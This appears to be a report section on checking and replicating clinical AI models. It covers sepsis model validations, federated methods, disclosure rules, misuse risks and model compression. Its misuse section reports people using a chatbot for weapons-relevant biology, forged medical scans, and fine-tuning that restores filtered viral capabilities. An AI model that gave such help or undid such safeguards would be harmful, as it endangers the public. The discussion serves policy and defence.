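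Other hospitals ran their own tests. For example, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two county emergency departments. Wong and colleagues report that several outside tests found the first version of the Epic model inaccurate. They suggest three causes: the model used antibiotics as an input, Epic had judged it against labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and it did not transfer well between hospitals.

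In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed these problems. It replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. Dutta and colleagues report that the new model learns from the Sepsis-3 clinical definition and is trained locally on each hospital's own past patients. Local training probably makes the model more accurate, but it also makes the model harder to check, because there is no longer a single Epic model. A good result at one hospital is only indirect evidence about the version used at another.

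### Hidden test sets

A third party can collect patient records that no developer has seen and use them to test models. It keeps the records and the correct answers private. Developers send in their trained models, and the third party runs them all on the same patients and publishes the scores.

The PhysioNet Challenges, the annual competitions that Clifford leads, work this way and attract about 100 teams each. The organisers never release the test data, and they limit each team to 15 entries (five in a trial period and ten afterwards) so that nobody can work out the hidden answers by repeated guessing.

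The limit also reduces the role of luck. Suppose a team submits several equally accurate models, each correct for about 80% of patients in general, and the organisers score them on 1,000 hidden patients. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of 15 would score about 82.2% on average and the best of 1,000 about 84.1%.

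A hidden test set can confirm a particular model's accuracy on a particular group of patients. The PhysioNet organisers also retrain each model, which tests technical reproducibility and would reveal weights that the submitted code could not have produced. They limit training and testing time, partly so that teams with more computing power do not have a large advantage.

Hidden test sets don't reveal faults that the training and test data share. If both include doctors' antibiotic orders, a model can score well by detecting what doctors already suspect. If both contain the same labelling mistakes, the winner may be the model that best reproduces them. Testing on patients from the same hospitals also reveals little about how a model will perform elsewhere, which made the withheld hospital system in the 2019 sepsis competition informative.

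The organisers also have to choose a useful score. Their 2025 score accounted for how many definitive blood tests the regional health system in Brazil could carry out, since flagging more people than clinics can test does little good.

Companies could submit commercial models to a similar service without publishing anything. Harish and colleagues want policymakers to set one up with regularly updated test data. They suggest that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, could run it. When they wrote, the FDA had no neutral dataset for testing developers' models.

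### Sending the model to each hospital

In federated evaluation, the model travels to the patients' records and only the results come back:

1. A coordinator decides which patients to include, how to define the outcome and which measures to report.
2. The developer supplies the model as a package that runs on each hospital's own computers.
3. Each hospital converts its records into the inputs the model expects, runs the model and calculates the results.
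4. The hospital checks the results for small counts that could identify someone, then sends the coordinator only the totals.

This protects the records better than it protects the model, because every hospital holds a working copy. A company worried about copying can encrypt the package or rely on a contract.

The 2026 test of Epic's second version, by Wong and colleagues, followed much the same plan, except that the model was already installed. Four health systems each analysed their own patients and then compared results. Each had fitted the model to its own past patients, so the study tested four related models:

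| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC, judging each stay as a whole | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, judging every score separately | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
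| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan's version would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even at the thresholds in the table, at least 74% of the patients flagged at each site did not have sepsis.

One AUROC row evaluates the model over a whole stay, and the other evaluates each score separately. Whole-stay evaluation gives the model credit for picking out the right patients, even if most of its scores for them were uninformative. But a doctor looking at a single score wants to know whether that score means anything. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises many earlier studies for relying on whole-stay evaluation. Only one in every 24 to 69 scores above the threshold, depending on the site, was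 followed by sepsis within four hours.

The second version did better at every site than the first, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The comparison may slightly favour the second version, because the first ran silently and so could not influence what doctors ordered.

The sites also tested whether the model was just following the doctors. When they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the AUROC for whole stays fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the similar, earlier Michigan test, the model's first version had dropped to 0.47. Epic therefore seems to have fixed most of the label leakage, although the two studies' methods were not identical.

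Federated evaluation can show whether a model works at the hospitals that take part, so it is a strong test of conceptual reproducibility, but it misses problems in the evaluation plan those hospitals share. On Epic's advice, the four sites ignored scores from the first hour for patients who had no blood count yet, and left out anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed almost a third of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the accuracy figures do not apply to those patients.

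Mistakes at a single hospital are also hard to find. No site could look at another's records, so an error in converting the data could be mistaken for a real difference between hospitals. The study could not confirm Epic's own figures, which came from other patients, although the similar results make a serious error less likely.

### Training across hospitals

In federated training, the hospitals build a model instead of testing one. After each has trained a copy on its own patients, a central server averages their weights, usually giving larger hospitals more influence:

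w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / N

Here w_k is the set of weights from hospital k, n_k is its number of patients, and N is the total across all K hospitals. The server sends out the average and the process starts again.

The hospitals don't send patient records, but the gradients they send can reveal them. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies a patient's data, x, by some weights and adds a constant. For each unit in that layer, the gradient for the weights equals x times the gradient for the constant. If a hospital sends gradients calculated from a single patient, anyone who receives them can usually divide the first by the second and recover x exactly. With many patients, the gradients are added together and are much harder to separate. That is why Ziller and colleagues' simulated attacker rebuilt far fewer scans from realistic batches than from single scans.

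Hospitals can hide their individual updates with secure aggregation. One hospital adds a random number to a weight and another subtracts the same number, so the server gets the right total without receiving either hospital's true figure. But the server can then no longer check a single hospital's update for mistakes or sabotage. The finished model may also still reveal who was in the training data. To limit that risk, the hospitals need differential privacy, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

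Federated training is a weak check on a published result. It can confirm that a training method works on records from several hospitals, but the coordinator cannot read those records and can easily miss mislabelled patients or people who appear at two hospitals. Repeating the training is also difficult because every hospital has to keep the same data and agree to take part again.

Early studies did little to make up for this. In *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data*, Crowson, Moukheiber and colleagues (2022) found only 13 studies up to October 2020 that had trained a model across genuinely separate institutions. They ranged from two sites with 27 CT scans to 50 hospitals with 28,000 patients. Seven provided their model or code, and only one supplied a package that outsiders could run on their own data. The reviewers judged six of the 13 at high risk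 of bias. The field has grown much since, so these figures may no longer be typical.

### Confidential review

Someone has to see the data and the code to find a mistake in the original training. If the owner will not publish them, an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and examine them on a computer that the owner controls. A thorough auditor would rebuild the patient group, rerun the training, compare the result with the published figures and read a sample of patients' charts to check the labels. The auditor would then publish a verdict and a list of what the audit covered, but none of the secret material.

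Such an audit can confirm technical reproducibility, and it is the only one of these methods that could reliably have caught the over-sampling mistake in the research on preterm birth. It cannot show that the model will work at another hospital. It can also miss anything the auditor lacks the time or knowledge to look for, and readers have to trust the verdict. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

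Regulators already do limited checks of this kind. According to Harish and colleagues, at least 90% of the AI tools that the FDA had approved by January 2022 had come through its 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is equivalent to one already approved. The FDA can examine confidential evidence, but it generally assesses the company's test results and does not retrain the model, so clearance is not an audit of the original training.

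Confidential checks can also find problems without the public hearing about them. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in the pilot's first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a website that was not ready. The agency did not announce this, and the records became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them.

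In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinician review, so clinicians overturned more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve. Publishing that figure would not have exposed anyone's code or weights. A regulator that reviews a model in confidence should at least publish what it tested and what it found.

### What US developers have to disclose

Two sets of federal rules govern disclosure, one for health-record software and one for medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, together called a model card. These include who built and paid for the tool, whom it is meant for, what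 data it was trained on, how the developer tested it, how accurate it is and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes a predictive tool as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, whatever its purpose or level of risk. This definition includes sepsis alerts. But Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the rule's duty applies only to tools supplied as part of certified software, and the information goes to users rather than the public. A model card lets a hospital compare the developer's figures with its own, but it does not contain enough information to rerun the training.

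This duty ends when ONC's new rule takes effect. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives that date as 28 December 2026. ONC proposed the change in December 2025, less than a year after the duty began. The proposal, summarized in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria as well as the model cards. The final version, which came out in October 2026, removes only 14 of the criteria, but it still removes the model cards and the duty to manage risks.

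In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC describes the whole rule as a way to reduce burdens on developers and support innovation. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the expected savings from all the rule's changes, not just the end of model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it proposed the rule.

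A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels on food. Some commenters gave a good answer to ONC's first argument, pointing out that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not for a doctor in the middle of a shift. ONC's point about usefulness is also weak, because developers had been supplying the cards for less than a year when it made the proposal, which was hardly long enough to find out whether they were useful.

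For devices that need FDA clearance, the agency publishes a summary of the evidence, and the developer must supply labelling that explains the intended use. Neither has to include code, weights or training data, since the law protects trade secrets in an application. In non-binding draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that labelling describe an AI device's training data and its accuracy in different patient groups. The agency does not appear to have changed these duties by regulation in 2025 or 2026, but in January 2026 it revised its guidance on decision-support software, leaving more of that software outside device review.

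ONC's argument that the FDA will look after safety therefore fails for many of these tools. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the information on such a tool's model card will have to ask for it in its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require details of the training data, testing and monitoring, and to require them again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a small hospital that depends on one vendor may not be able to, and outside researchers have no contract through which to request the information.

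## How could shared clinical models and data be misused, and what limits the harm?

Google kept its breast-screening model private partly because it feared that people would use it without regulatory oversight. Whether that fear justifies secrecy depends on who might misuse a released model or dataset and how much it would add to what they can already do. Companies and governments have used shared health and genetic data in ways the people who supplied it may not have expected, and researchers have forged convincing scans in an experiment. Biological or chemical misuse could do far more harm, but this risk mainly concerns models of genomes, pathogens and drug molecules, and hardly arises with a model that predicts sepsis.

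### Profiling by insurers, employers and states

An insurer could re-identify one of its customers in shared records. It could also download a disease-risk model and run it on information it already holds about its customers. Using the model this way would not require identifying anyone in the training data, so neither removing names nor differential privacy would prevent it. An employer could score job applicants in the same way.

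In 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had let several companies that serve the insurance industry use its data, including one developing personal health scores. UK Biobank had approved the projects as health research, and the data were de-identified. There is no public evidence that an insurer used the results against a volunteer, so harm to individuals by this route remains hypothetical. US law bars health insurers and most employers from using people's genetic information against them, but the ban does not cover life insurance.

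A state has profiled people, though with genetic samples rather than a clinical model. In 2019 the New York Times reported that scientists linked to the Chinese police had compared the DNA of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with samples that a Yale geneticist had shared for research. Withholding a model's weights would do little to stop a government that can collect its own data and train its own model.

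### Forged scans and invented records

In 2019 researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used public lung scans to train software that could add or remove signs of cancer. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering misread most of the altered scans. A fraudster might use such software to support an insurance claim or fake a trial result, although no such case seems to be well documented. Forgers benefit most from the release of image generators and large collections of real scans. Diagnostic models are less useful to them because they only label images. Hospitals can have the scanner digitally sign each image, which reveals any later change regardless of who has the forging software.

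People can invent records without AI, and secrecy can make this kind of fraud easier. In 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted two studies of COVID-19 patients after Surgisphere, the company that had supplied the data, refused to let independent auditors see it.

### Clinical use of research models

A clinic could download a research model and rely on it for patients it was never tested on. This misuse would usually be well-intentioned, and public weights make it easy. There seems to be no well-documented case of a downloaded research model harming a patient. The closest evidence comes from Epic's first sepsis model, a commercial product whose weights were secret. Hospitals used it widely although it missed most sepsis cases in the Michigan test, so secrecy did not prevent unsafe use.

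Developers can reduce this risk by stating which patients a model suits and what tests a hospital should run before using it. Some also ask users to agree to limits on how they use the model. For example, users who download one set of Stanford's clinical weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, must have the usual credentials and agree not to run experiments with the model that harm human subjects.

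### Biological and chemical misuse

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, reported that drug-discovery software could be misused to propose thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours. They did not make any of the molecules.

Some models trained on proteins or genomes can propose new biological sequences, which is useful for developing medicines but could also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Unlike chatbots, these models cannot recognise a harmful purpose and refuse requests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore concludes that most of the protection has to come from controls around the model.

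No known attack has involved a specialised biological model. The nearest recent cases involved a general chatbot, Anthropic's Claude. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic was able to block the chats because Claude runs on computers it controls.

Experiments have given mixed results on how much AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), from a network of laboratories that develops protein-design software, describes tests in which people with little training used language models to match or beat PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting virology protocols. In a separate study, novices with language models were not significantly better at physical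 laboratory tasks than those using ordinary internet resources. The US National Academies also concluded in a report that AI does not remove the difficulty of producing and testing a pathogen. These findings suggest that an attack by a novice is unlikely for now, but they are less reassuring about a skilled group with its own laboratory.

### Controlling hazardous training data by level

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling the most hazardous training data before AI developers can get them. They argue that computing power and coding skill are now widely available, while new laboratory data on viruses are still expensive and take expertise to produce. Models also tend to perform poorly on viruses that their training data left out. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

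| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open to everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, persist or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
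| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause illness, and resist immunity or treatment | Approved uses, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the natural forms | The level 3 controls, plus advance screening |

Nearly all biological data would stay at level 0. That should include almost all the scans, heart tracings and hospital records that clinical models use, although privacy rules would still apply to them.

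An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included these protections because NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have little chance of overturning a refusal. Pannu (2025), who co-wrote the proposal, testified to Congress that it should have the White House's science office formalise a framework for biological data controls. The levels still appear to be only a proposal.

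One objection is that access controls could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that scientists shared the virus's first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and that vaccine developers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early research on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have fallen into level 3 or 4. The proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but a committee would have had to recognise COVID-19 as one while its scale was still unclear. An exception that took effect automatically, with the committee deciding only whether to end it, would largely meet this objection.

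Bray argues in *Biological Smoke Detectors* that restricting AI's access to biological data reflects a misunderstanding of the threat and distracts from better defences. Detection would also help against natural outbreaks, but governments can pay for it and still restrict a small amount of data. The burden on poorer laboratories is a more practical concern. Rosetta Commons reports a warning that badly designed safeguards could hold back researchers who depend on free software to study disease. Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to pay for the secure environments, since small laboratories could not afford their own.

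The levels also assume, perhaps wrongly, that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more hazardous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses function from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if such predictions work more generally. The rules would apply only to new data, so the many viral sequences already online would remain available.

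### How well does leaving out hazardous data work?

Some developers already exclude hazardous data voluntarily. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from more than 128,000 genomes, can predict the effects of mutations and generate new sequences. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Evo 2's developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, then publicly released the code, training data and weights. ScienceBlog reports that when the developers tested the exclusion, Evo 2 did no better than chance on certain tasks involving the excluded viruses, and attempts to make it produce harmful viral proteins gave "effectively random" sequences.

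Filtering a model's training data does not give lasting protection against someone who sets out to undo it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of protein models. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and nearly as good at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. But further training on the missing kind of data restored the lost performance, and this took only modest computing resources even for the largest models. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited this kind of filtering as a reason why releasing weights is safe. Filtering is likely to reduce casual misuse, but it offers little assurance against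 a capable group.

These results support the case for controlling data, because leaving data out of a model's training is effective only while those data are hard to get. They also show the limits of the proposed levels, which would protect future laboratory measurements but not the public sequences that could undo an exclusion like Evo 2's.

For now, developers decide for themselves what is hazardous. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model trained on viruses and judges its risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. That may well be right, but Pannu says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data pose a meaningful risk, so developers have to guess.

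### Why a release is irreversible

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, deleting the original page does not remove their copies. Anyone with a copy can remove the built-in safeguards and pass it on without the developer knowing. Contracts help only a little, as the unconfirmed deletions at UK Biobank show. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) therefore recommends full public release only for tools with very little potential for misuse. For riskier tools, it recommends stricter checks on users, with lighter checks if the developer hosts the model and people use it online. The report, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, covers biological tools, but most of its measures would also work for clinical models.

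### Ways to limit misuse

Developers can limit harm by withholding only the hazardous part of their work. Microsoft published a study of weaknesses in the software that companies use to screen DNA orders, but restricted some of the data and tools. Researchers must apply for these through a biosecurity organisation. The restriction stops misuse by people who could not recreate the missing part themselves. Most honest replicators are unaffected, but anyone checking a claim about the restricted part has to apply. Developers can also leave viruses out of a model, but this makes it less useful to scientists who study viruses.

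In a **staged release**, a developer gives selected users early access while others prepare for the risks. In *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings give the example of OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme, which offers trusted developers and government partners access for work on biodefence and public health. Staging only delays misuse by outsiders, so it helps only if someone uses the time, for example to improve DNA screening. It also makes honest replicators outside the chosen group wait, while rivals inside it get a head start. Trump and colleagues want developers to state in advance what would end the restriction and to publish what changed during it. They warn that the pause could otherwise become "a moat, a liability shield" for the company. A clinical developer could do the same by first giving a model to hospitals that agree to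 run it silently and publish the results.

**Identity checks** block automated accounts and deter people who want to stay anonymous. For tools of low but not negligible risk, Carter and Butchello suggest checking an email address and an affiliation. For the riskiest tools, they would also check identity documents and evidence of a specific project. Such checks do not stop an approved researcher with bad intentions or someone using a colleague's account, as happened at UK Biobank. They can also exclude honest researchers at new or poorly funded institutions, especially in poorer countries, so Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria. One of their interviewees said some scientists might not want to reveal their research interests for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

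**Use-based licences.** A licence can let anyone examine a model but forbid certain uses, such as setting insurance premiums or treating patients without regulatory approval. It works best against insurers, employers and hospitals, which have assets and reputations to lose, and hardly at all against fraudsters or hostile states. These restrictions usually do little to hinder replication, although vague wording may deter cautious institutions from using the model. For higher-risk biological tools, Carter and Butchello recommend forbidding users to pass the model on and requiring a signed agreement instead of a tick-box.

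**Hosted access with logging.** If people can use a model only through an online interface, the developer can log requests, investigate unusual patterns, block an account or switch the model off. These controls work against insurers and fraudsters as well as people seeking help to cause biological harm, provided the developer can recognise misuse. The host can also refuse particular requests, as the web version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, does for certain viral proteins. Hosting also helps honest users who lack the computers or skills to run a model. But researchers trying to replicate a published result cannot examine the model's weights, and they depend on the host to keep the exact version that produced it. Testing a hosted clinical model also means sending patients' records to the host, which many hospitals may not be allowed to do.

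Publishing only a model's accuracy figures and description, without its weights, prevents anyone, whether an insurer or a clinic, from using the model unless they can build their own. Honest researchers trying to replicate the results lose the most, because they cannot test the model on new patients.

AI agents are making that last measure less effective. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four AI models to rebuild selected functions of three biological design tools, giving them the training data and either the paper or only its abstract. Each attempt had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. All four models matched a tool whose code and weights are secret, at an average cost of about $13 an attempt. The best model also matched a well-known protein-design tool when given only the abstract. None clearly reproduced the most complex tool, and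 one model returned a table of known structures instead of building a generator.

This test probably overstates how easily an outsider could copy a secret tool. The agents had the right training data, the score for the secret tool measured only whether its molecules were valid, and the AI models may have memorized the public tools during their own training. Even so, keeping a simple tool's code and weights secret offers little protection if its data are public. Honest replicators can use the same agents to test whether a method works, but they cannot tell from a rebuilt model whether the original figures were correct.

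### What does a release add?

The marginal-risk test compares the harm people could do with a release to the harm they could already do with existing models, data and other tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a version for open AI models in 2024. Assessors must specify who might misuse the model and what harm they could do, then consider existing defences and how easily people could strengthen them. A fair comparison also counts how the release helps defenders and people checking the work.

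A new chest X-ray classifier that is slightly more accurate than existing ones would add little to the risk of profiling, because an insurer that already holds X-rays could run one of the public models in the TorchXRayVision library. The classifier also cannot forge a scan or design a virus. The main added risk is that clinics might use it without testing it on their own patients because of its better accuracy. Clear instructions and medical-device rules address that risk better than withholding the model. If misuse were the only concern, the developers should normally release it. Privacy has to be assessed separately, because other public classifiers reveal nothing about the new model's training patients unless those classifiers were trained on the same people.

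The risk of sharing a genomic generator is harder to judge. If the model has the same abilities as Evo 2 and its training data exclude the same viruses, sharing it adds little risk, because Evo 2 is already public. If its developers include public sequences of human viruses, the model saves a skilled misuser some work but offers little beyond what they could get by training Evo 2 further, while a less skilled misuser gains more. The added risk could be much greater if the developers train it on new, unpublished measurements of what makes a virus spread or escape immunity, because outsiders could not then build an equivalent themselves.

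The test is weak here because each release raises the baseline for the next. Ten developers could each correctly conclude that their model adds little, yet together make a dangerous ability widely available. Developers should therefore also compare each release with what was available before the first one.

The possible harms also differ greatly in size. Physical barriers make a successful biological attack unlikely, but a pandemic could kill millions, so even a small added probability matters. Pannu argues that such worst cases are worth preventing even when nobody can say how likely they are. Rosetta Commons reports that others think biological AI helps defenders more than attackers, because the same tools can speed up work on antitoxins, diagnostic tests and treatments. Developers of a generator trained on new data about human viruses could preserve much of that benefit by giving vetted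 researchers hosted access, and could still release the weights later if the evidence supported it.

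## Can smaller or compressed models make replication affordable?

Even when developers release everything, a team may lack the computers to use it. Compressing a large trained model makes it much cheaper to run, often with little loss of accuracy, so it can help outsiders check a published figure. It does not make the original training cheaper to repeat. Many groups can afford to train a small model from scratch, but that does not test the claim made about the large one.

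Computing costs are an obstacle to replication mostly for language models and other large networks. Many clinical models can be replicated without much computing. For example, a laptop can fit a logistic regression for sepsis, so the main obstacle is getting the patient records.

### Rerunning costs hours and retraining can cost years

To rerun a model, a computer has to hold its weights in memory. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take 140 GB, more than a single 80 GB processor can hold. At 4 bits each, they take 35 GB. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project whose only graphics processor had 16 GB of memory, which limited it to models with about 8 billion weights. At 4 bits each, the same processor could hold about 24 billion weights, with some memory left for the text.

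The text given to a model also takes up memory. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that 70-billion-weight models can run on a 40 GB processor at 4 bits. One of the models in that study, Llama-3.3-70B, fit with less than 2 GB to spare. But when Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) gave a similar model whole patient records in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, it needed up to 53.6 GB.

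Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per weight for each token it reads. Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked 1,664 questions about records of up to 26,739 tokens. Even if every record had been that long, a processor doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would have needed only about four and a half hours to run a 70-billion-weight model on all the questions.

Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the software must also work out how to change each weight:

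operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

| Model | Training tokens | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 billion | 83 hours |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion) | 2.46 trillion | 8 years |
| 70 billion weights | 1.4 trillion | 47 years |
| Llama-3-8B (8 billion) | 15 trillion | 57 years |

A thousand processors working with perfect efficiency could do the 47-year job in 17 days. At $2 an hour per processor, that would cost about $800,000, compared with $170 for the smallest model. A model that is cheap to run can still be very expensive to retrain. Llama-3-8B, in the last row, fits on modest hardware, but its developers trained it on so much text that retraining it would cost more than training the 70-billion-weight model in the table. OLMo's developers published their training data and procedure, so an outsider could in principle repeat the training,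 but few hospitals or universities could pay for it.

### Four ways to reduce the cost

**Quantisation** rounds the weights so that each needs fewer bits. Woergaard and Selvan (2026), in *FairQuant*, use a standard version:

1. The software divides the weights into groups and finds the largest in each, ignoring minus signs.
2. It divides that weight by 2^(b−1) − 1, where b is the number of bits, to get a scale s. At 4 bits the divisor is 7.
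3. It divides every weight in the group by s, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number.
4. To run the model, it multiplies the stored numbers by s again.

If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, the scale is 0.10, and a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.20. If the largest is 7.0, the scale is 1, and the same weight is rounded to zero. One unusually large weight can therefore erase much of the information in its group. More careful methods run sample text through the model and adjust the weights to offset the rounding errors.

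**Pruning** sets some weights to zero. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. Another method, SNIP, multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the model's error depends on it, then removes the weights that matter least. Developers may then retrain the remaining weights. Pruning saves memory only if the software stores the zeros compactly, and it saves time only if the hardware can skip them.

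**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Both models read the same example and produce a score z for each possible answer. The software turns the scores into probabilities by taking e^(z/T) for each answer and dividing by the total. It then adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = T² × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer i, and the loss is zero when they agree exactly. The temperature T, often about 2, spreads the probabilities more evenly. This helps the student learn, for example, that the teacher gave heart failure a substantial probability, second to pneumonia, which a single label would not show. Developers often add a second term that trains the student to match the true labels. If developers can see only the teacher's written answers, they can train the student on those instead,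 which is called hard distillation.

**Low-rank fine-tuning**, or LoRA, adapts a trained model to a new task without changing its original weights. For each large table of weights, W, it trains two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product to W, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 8 and A at 8 by 4,096, LoRA trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

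The main saving is in memory. Ordinary training often needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion weights. The same weights take 4 GB when frozen at 4 bits, plus a few more GB for the correction and the text. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take at most about 20 minutes of processor time. A small group can therefore repeat the last stage of a clinical language model's training, but not the years of computing that came before it.

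### How well compressed models do on clinical tasks

In one of the more realistic tests, Saukkoriipi and colleagues asked models about the records of 183 Finnish patients who had been screened or treated for breast cancer. The questions included which breast had the tumour and whether drug treatment came before surgery. The models ran on a computer with two 80 GB processors and no outside connection.

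| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Peak memory, 16 bits to 4 bits | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% | 148 to 54 GB | 0.123 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% | 62 to 21 GB | 0.083 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 92.1% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 71 to 36 GB | 0.193 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% | 79.3% | 72.6% | 23 to 13 GB | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.3% | 15 to 10 GB | 0.059 |
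| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 74.5% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 18 to 12 GB | 0.156 |

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, measured here on a multiple-choice version of the test. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and neither medical model clearly beat general models of similar size. The 30-billion-weight model at 4 bits was almost as accurate as the best model at 16 bits and used about a seventh of the memory. An oncologist found clinically significant errors in 48 of the best model's 1,664 answers, so even that model was not safe to use unsupervised.

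The collapse of Llama-3.1-70B at 8 bits is odd, because 8 bits preserve more detail than 4. Zhan and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 73% to 56% at 8 bits but only to 71% at 4. The cause is probably how the 8-bit software handled these particular models. Anyone who tried to replicate the result with only the 8-bit version would have wrongly concluded that the published figure was false.

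*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested a different 8-bit method on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. No model lost more than 1.9% of its score on multiple-choice tests. The paper calls 8-bit compression "universally safe", which the Finnish results contradict. Its 4-bit results varied more but are hard to interpret. The largest multiple-choice loss, 19.7%, was a fall from 21.3% to 17.1% on four-option questions, and both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Another model lost 26.8% of its score on emergency cases, but there were only 19 cases and each model marked its own answers, so compression may have changed the marking too.

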